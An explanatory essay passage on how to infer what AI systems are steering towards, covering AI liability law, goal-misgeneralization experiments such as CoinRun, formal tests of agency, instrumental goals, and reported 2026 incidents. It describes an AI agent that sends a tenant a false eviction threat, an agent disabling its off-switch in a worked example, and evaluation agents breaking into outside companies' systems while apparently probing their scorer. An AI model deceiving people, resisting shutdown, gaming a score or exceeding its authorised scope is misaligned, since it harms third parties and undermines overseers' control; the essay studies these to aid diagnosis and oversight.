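The proposal lets a court rule on a case without deciding whether a machine has a mind. It also suits the way companies produce AI systems. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public, and a court can ask what reasonable care required of each.

One objection is that although a chatbot can't be intimidated, its developer can be, and may block all criticism of politicians, even true criticism, to be safe. Ayres and Balkin consider the public's interest in hearing such speech, but reply that we don't excuse a human speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice just because people want to listen. That reply covers only knowing or reckless falsehoods, while they propose to hold developers liable for merely careless ones, even though a newspaper that made the same careless mistake about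 a senator would not be liable.

A standard of reasonable care also leaves some victims without compensation. If the makers of the cancer program took every sensible precaution, a patient with a false diagnosis would lose a negligence case. Ayres and Balkin keep strict liability where it already exists, but their general standard for AI is reasonableness, so they narrow Matthias's gap without closing it. And liability applies only after harm has occurred. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes acting earlier, by designing AI agents to obey the law.

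Gervais and Nay object to the premise that AI lacks intentions. They think the law's idea of intent never depended on minds as much as this premise implies, and they would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They support this with experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing an objective after repeated failures and whether they invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Their disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is smaller than it looks, because both pairs ascribe intentions to programs and want people to answer for what programs do.

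An agent that keeps pursuing an objective when things go wrong is showing goal-directed behaviour, but Ayres and Balkin's presumption does not take this evidence into account. It covers every foreseeable outcome, including accidents that the program was not steering towards, and omits unforeseeable ones, even if the program pursued them persistently. That may be acceptable for deciding who pays, but it leaves out the most useful fact for predicting what the program will do next, as people had to in 2026 after AI agents under test broke into outside companies' systems.

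### One letter and three tests

Suppose a property company in California uses an AI agent to write to its tenants. Its instructions are to keep the number of tenants behind on rent as low as possible. In May the agent writes to a woman who owes $900, falsely saying that a court has ordered her eviction. She moves out that night and pays for a motel.

The developer's specification describes a tool for polite reminders, and the company's emails discuss only collecting the rent on time. Nobody meant to deceive her, so a claim that depends on the designer's intent, such as one that the developer set out to defraud tenants, would fail. A court that applied the majority's inquiry in Quoine to software of this kind would also find no guilty knowledge.

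The answer is different under a foreseeability test. By 2026 any competent developer knows that language models sometimes state falsehoods, and a careful company would have checked letters that mention courts before sending them. The woman can argue that both the developer and the company were negligent, and AB 316 prevents either from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. Her case is weaker if the company had checked thousands of letters without finding one false threat, and stronger if another tenant had complained in April.

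Neither test explains why the agent wrote the letter. It may have made a random error, since real letters about unpaid rent often mention courts. Or it may have been steering towards fewer tenants in arrears, and the threat was a way of getting there, because a tenant who leaves is no longer a tenant who owes rent. An investigator can separate these by disturbing the system. It would not be enough to see whether the agent threatens tenants who have paid, because letters to them wouldn't discuss arrears in the first place. A better test uses tenants who are behind with their rent but whom the instructions exclude from the count. Then the investigator can block any mention of courts and see what replaces it. The results might look like this:

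| 1,000 test letters to tenants in arrears | If the threats are random errors | If the agent is steering towards a lower count |
|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 30 false court orders | 30 false court orders |
| These tenants do not affect the count | 30 false court orders | None |
| Mentions of courts blocked | No false threats | 30 false threats of other kinds, such as a visit from the sheriff |

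The block on mentions of courts is a reasonable fix if the left-hand results are right. If the right-hand results are right instead, the block only changes which threat the agent makes, and the company needs to change the objective or stop having the agent handle the letters.

The woman's claim for the motel bill doesn't depend on which column is correct, because a careful company would have stopped the letter either way, but the next tenant's claim may depend on it. If the company reads the investigator's report in June and blocks the word "court" but doesn't change the objective, it will find it very hard to argue that a false threat about the sheriff in July was unforeseeable.

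## 2018–2026: inferring the goals of trained systems

The property company wrote its agent's instructions itself and still needed an experiment to find out what the agent was steering towards. This is normal for trained systems, because nobody writes down what the finished network will steer towards. An engineer who builds a thermostat sets its reference value, whereas one who trains a neural network chooses a specified objective, usually a score, and a procedure that adjusts the network's weights until its behaviour scores well. Several quite different goals may produce the same score on everything the network encounters in training, and nothing in the procedure favours the one the engineer intended.

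In 1960, Wiener warned about people putting the wrong purpose into a machine. But a trained system can go wrong even when it is trained on a good score.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places.

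The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. An agent that gets stuck or dies has failed differently, because it has lost its skills.

Counting coins alone could have made the agent look moderately successful and hidden the problem, because an agent running to the right will often touch the coin by chance. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

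It was also unclear whether the agent was running to the right or heading for the end wall, next to where the coin used to be. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made it possible to pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right.

The same system was trained using an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming and guides the actor's learning. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, and it did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, the actor went right, and the critic's estimate was highest near the wall, so it would be hard to say which of these was the system's goal.

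In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This agent less obviously learned the wrong goal, since its training had never distinguished colour from shape. All these failures are arguably still faults in the specification, because the training levels help determine what the network pursues. That is a reasonable way to assign the blame, but it requires designers to notice every feature that happens to accompany the reward.

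Once researchers have noticed that two possible goals coincide in training, the remedy can be a small change to the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour in the test. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The 2023 follow-up reports another agent that corrected its goal by continuing to learn in the test levels, without any information about reward there. But a maze agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the researchers had scattered the cheese over quite a large region. In all these experiments, the researchers knew which two things to separate because they had put them together themselves.

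### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues also wanted a formal way to say that an agent was pursuing the wrong goal, as opposed to none. They took one from Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which turns Dennett's physical and intentional stances into rival explanations of the same behaviour. A device explanation states what the system does in each situation. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best step towards it. If the two are equally likely beforehand, then

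P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device rule listed a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are 24 such combinations, so nearly 300 trillion rules are possible. The agent explanation had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes.

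When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, so the probability that it was an agent was about 0.999. When it ran in circles, its path was hundreds of millions of times as likely under the device explanation as under the agent explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

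A thermostat is a borderline case on this test, since "heat when it is below the setting" and "keep it near the setting" are about equally simple. The network in AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is much easier to classify, because a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The test therefore favours attributing goals to complicated mechanisms, as McCarthy had favoured ascribing beliefs to them.

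The test's result depends on which goals the investigator thinks to list. One triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the test classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that an observer might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals they had listed, so they did not test that explanation. An inspector who listed only room temperatures would misjudge the thermostat on the windowsill in the same way.

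Langosco and colleagues applied the test to a grid in which the target moved after training. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path going reliably to the target's old position came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that repeated some memorised moves and then wandered. The test can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, at least in a small grid. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is generally hard to decide beforehand how likely each possible goal is.

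### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe may look like an ideal way to stop the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

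In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

An experimenter can change either the ice or the cheese and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

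| What the experimenter changes | Chance of cheese heading right | Chance heading left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| The ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that heads left in the two middle cases and right in the others is choosing its direction because of where it leads. One that always heads right looks equally capable until conditions change. Kenton and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a program can use experiments like these to work out which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

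Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat doesn't adapt. It keeps switching the cooler on in a cold room and makes the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce different behaviour in a different environment, while the finished network, whose weights no longer change, would not adapt. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

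That may be true, but it makes the test less useful for finding out what a finished system steers towards. The training process in CoinRun adapts to the position of the coin, but the network it produced runs right. Similarly, the thermostat's designers wanted to control the temperature of rooms, but the unit on the windowsill keeps the sill at 20 °C. If an inspector includes the creation process, the test identifies what the designers wanted or what the training rewarded, and if not, it finds no agent. The inspector still needs the lamp to find out that the thermostat is controlling the temperature of the sill.

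The difficulty is smaller for systems that can adapt while in use, as a language model can when told that a button has a new effect. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI agents. It cites the 1943 cybernetics paper in saying that this kind of agency has something important in common with human agency.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a grid that it saw as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

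The fall from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model mostly fetched the key to open the door. The remaining 17% may reflect some tendency to collect keys, or an assumption that a key must be useful for something. A third grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key.

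### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

"Mostly" is not an answer that a yes-or-no test can give. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a number instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system with behaviour π, a possible goal U and n available actions at each decision,

MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

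Here q is a prediction of the system's behaviour. Each candidate q assumes that the system pursues U with some degree of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the sum covers all its decisions. The result measures how much better an observer can predict the system by assuming that it pursues U than by guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse can see a piece of cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of this kind gives it an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, which makes the average

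(0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chose at random would score zero. A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, since its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this result can give such a mouse a negative score.

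"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also tested its measure on agents that had to reach a target in a grid with a cliff. When the target was enlarged from one square to as many as four, the score of a perfect agent fell. More ways of behaving would now succeed, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the target. But when a computer searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour looked aimed at those alone. This illustrates Scheffler's objection that the same behaviour may fit several goals.

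A theorem in the same paper makes a similar problem precise. If a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the step as for the outcome. A delivery robot that can reach the top floor only by lift will appear at least as intent on taking the lift as on delivering the parcel.

Langosco and colleagues had already found an agent for which the difference mattered. It collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already had. Nobody could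 have learned from the training mazes alone whether it was after keys or chests.

### What behaviour cannot settle

MEG depends on what the investigator measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly predictable if we suppose that its goal is to perform those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would tell us little. If the investigator doesn't measure what the system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change with the system's surroundings, since it describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets.

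More observation would help with these problems, but it would not separate a system's goals from its beliefs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for a goal, and an environment the system might "believe" it is in, that together would make its behaviour ideal. They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. For example, if the goal is certain to be met whatever happens, any behaviour is ideal, including a stone's.

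There are usually many such descriptions. The windowsill thermostat, for example, could be described as wanting a warm sill or as being mistaken about the room. McGregor and colleagues see this variety as a strength of their theory, because they regard describing a system by its goals as optional. It is a problem for someone repairing the thermostat, who can avoid it by describing which temperature the thermostat controls and leaving out its beliefs.

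Their theory also shows how attributed beliefs can differ from a sensible reading of the evidence. Suppose the crew of a rescue plane are looking for a swimmer at night. There is a 60% chance that the swimmer is in the north cove and a 40% chance that the swimmer is in the south cove. The crew have two rafts and cannot see whether either reaches the swimmer. They drop the first in the north cove and learn nothing, so the swimmer is still more likely to be in the north. But they should drop the second in the south, because the second raft matters only if the first missed the swimmer. The crew act as if they knew the first drop had failed. An observer who inferred their beliefs from the second drop alone would conclude that they thought the swimmer was in the south.

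Arghal and colleagues name two further practical difficulties. A system may try to do a task and fail because it lacks the ability, and a system with a harmful goal may behave well during a test because that helps it later. They report that Everitt and others addressed the first difficulty in 2025 with a measure that accounts for a system's abilities. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others that behaviour reveals less about a system's goals when its internal model of the world differs from the real world.

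Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model by training small programs to read information from its internal activity as it crossed the grid. They recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, along with some of the moves the model was planning. Its actions were broadly consistent with these. The 1943 paper called this kind of investigation a functional study and set it aside. Such a study can help distinguish a model that goes the wrong way because it has misplaced the goal on its map from one that is aiming for somewhere else. But a map that shows the goal does not by itself show that the model is trying to get there.

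### Instrumental goals as features

The CoinRun agent kept heading for the end of the level, even when that no longer led to the coin. Many researchers worry more about means that stay useful. Acquiring money and computing power and avoiding being switched off would help an agent pursue almost any goal. AI researchers call such aims instrumental goals.

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues that we should regard instrumental goals as structural features of advanced AI systems rather than malfunctions. The argument starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it for that. An AI system is a complicated artefact, and its ends come from its designers, its training and the people who deploy it.

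Fourie then uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which concerns what must be true for an end to be achieved. If people want an agent to manage a warehouse for a year, it must keep running and have electricity for that year. These requirements follow from the end, the length of the task and the surroundings, so nobody has to give the agent a separate desire to survive. Fourie concludes that people should expect such tendencies and manage them, instead of hoping that engineers will eliminate them.

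He allows that some cases are accidental. A user's request, a quirk of training and a badly designed computer system may combine to make an agent look as if it is seeking power, although nothing in its imposed end required that. He also notes that the parts of an AI system may have different ends, which can conflict, as when a cloud company, a model developer and a shop all contribute to the same customer-service agent.

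An objection is that a behaviour can be both structural and a fault. Water under pressure will find a weak joint, and a plumber who understands why will still mend the pipe. The warehouse agent needs to keep running, but it doesn't need to prevent its owners from switching it off, and whether it gains by doing so depends on the objective they chose. Suppose it earns 1 point for finishing a job, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will stop it first. It expects 0.9 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. If the owners also give it 1 point for stopping when asked, it expects

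(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 1

without touching the switch, so it has nothing to gain by disabling it.

Fourie could reply that the owners would then have a different tendency to manage, because an agent with a difficult job could earn its point by provoking somebody into switching it off. He is probably right that designers cannot remove every unwanted means to a broad, long-term end, but that is a reason to give agents narrower ends as well as to manage the broad ones. He also acknowledges that empirical evidence about instrumental goals is limited, so his argument explains why we might expect them more than how often they occur.

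### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

This reading relies on evidence that is not available for a torpedo. The agents were language-oriented in Pask's sense, so METR could examine their reasoning and messages as well as their actions. Such evidence is valuable, but an investigator should check it against what the agents did, because a system's account of its reasons may be incomplete or wrong.

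Even if METR is right, people usually have a further reason for wanting to understand a scorer. The agents may have wanted a higher score, or they may have been unsure what the evaluators wanted, and the remedy depends on which is true. OpenAI could investigate by repeating the evaluation in a copy with no outside connection.

| What happens in the sealed copy | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
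| Intrusions stop when the agents know how the scorer works | They lacked information about the task | Changed instructions |
| Intrusions stop only when nothing the agents do affects their score | They were after the score | Retraining with a different objective |
| Intrusions continue in both cases | Some other goal, or a habit from training | Containment while researchers look for the cause |

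Containment makes sense in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on having the right explanation.

Meta blamed a partner's misconfiguration for an intrusion by one of its models. This kind of explanation depends on evidence about the test's settings, such as what the partner should have closed off but didn't, and suggests better containment as the remedy. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations, also during misconfigured evaluations.

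A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real company's systems, but not why it attacked them. A model instructed to break into practice targets might mistake a real system for one of them. Its goal would then be the one the evaluators gave it, and clearer instructions might be enough to fix the problem. Or it might recognise that the system was real and carry on, in which case its developer should consider retraining it. The intrusion could look the same in both cases, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator could repeat the test in a simulation, with clear signs in some runs that the target was off limits.

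OpenAI's response went beyond containment. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls and an external auditor. Such an auditor can check whether a company has corrected a partner's settings without having to infer any model's goal. But to check whether retraining has worked, the auditor needs a test in which the old and new goals lead to different behaviour, as the randomly placed coins did for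 the CoinRun agent.
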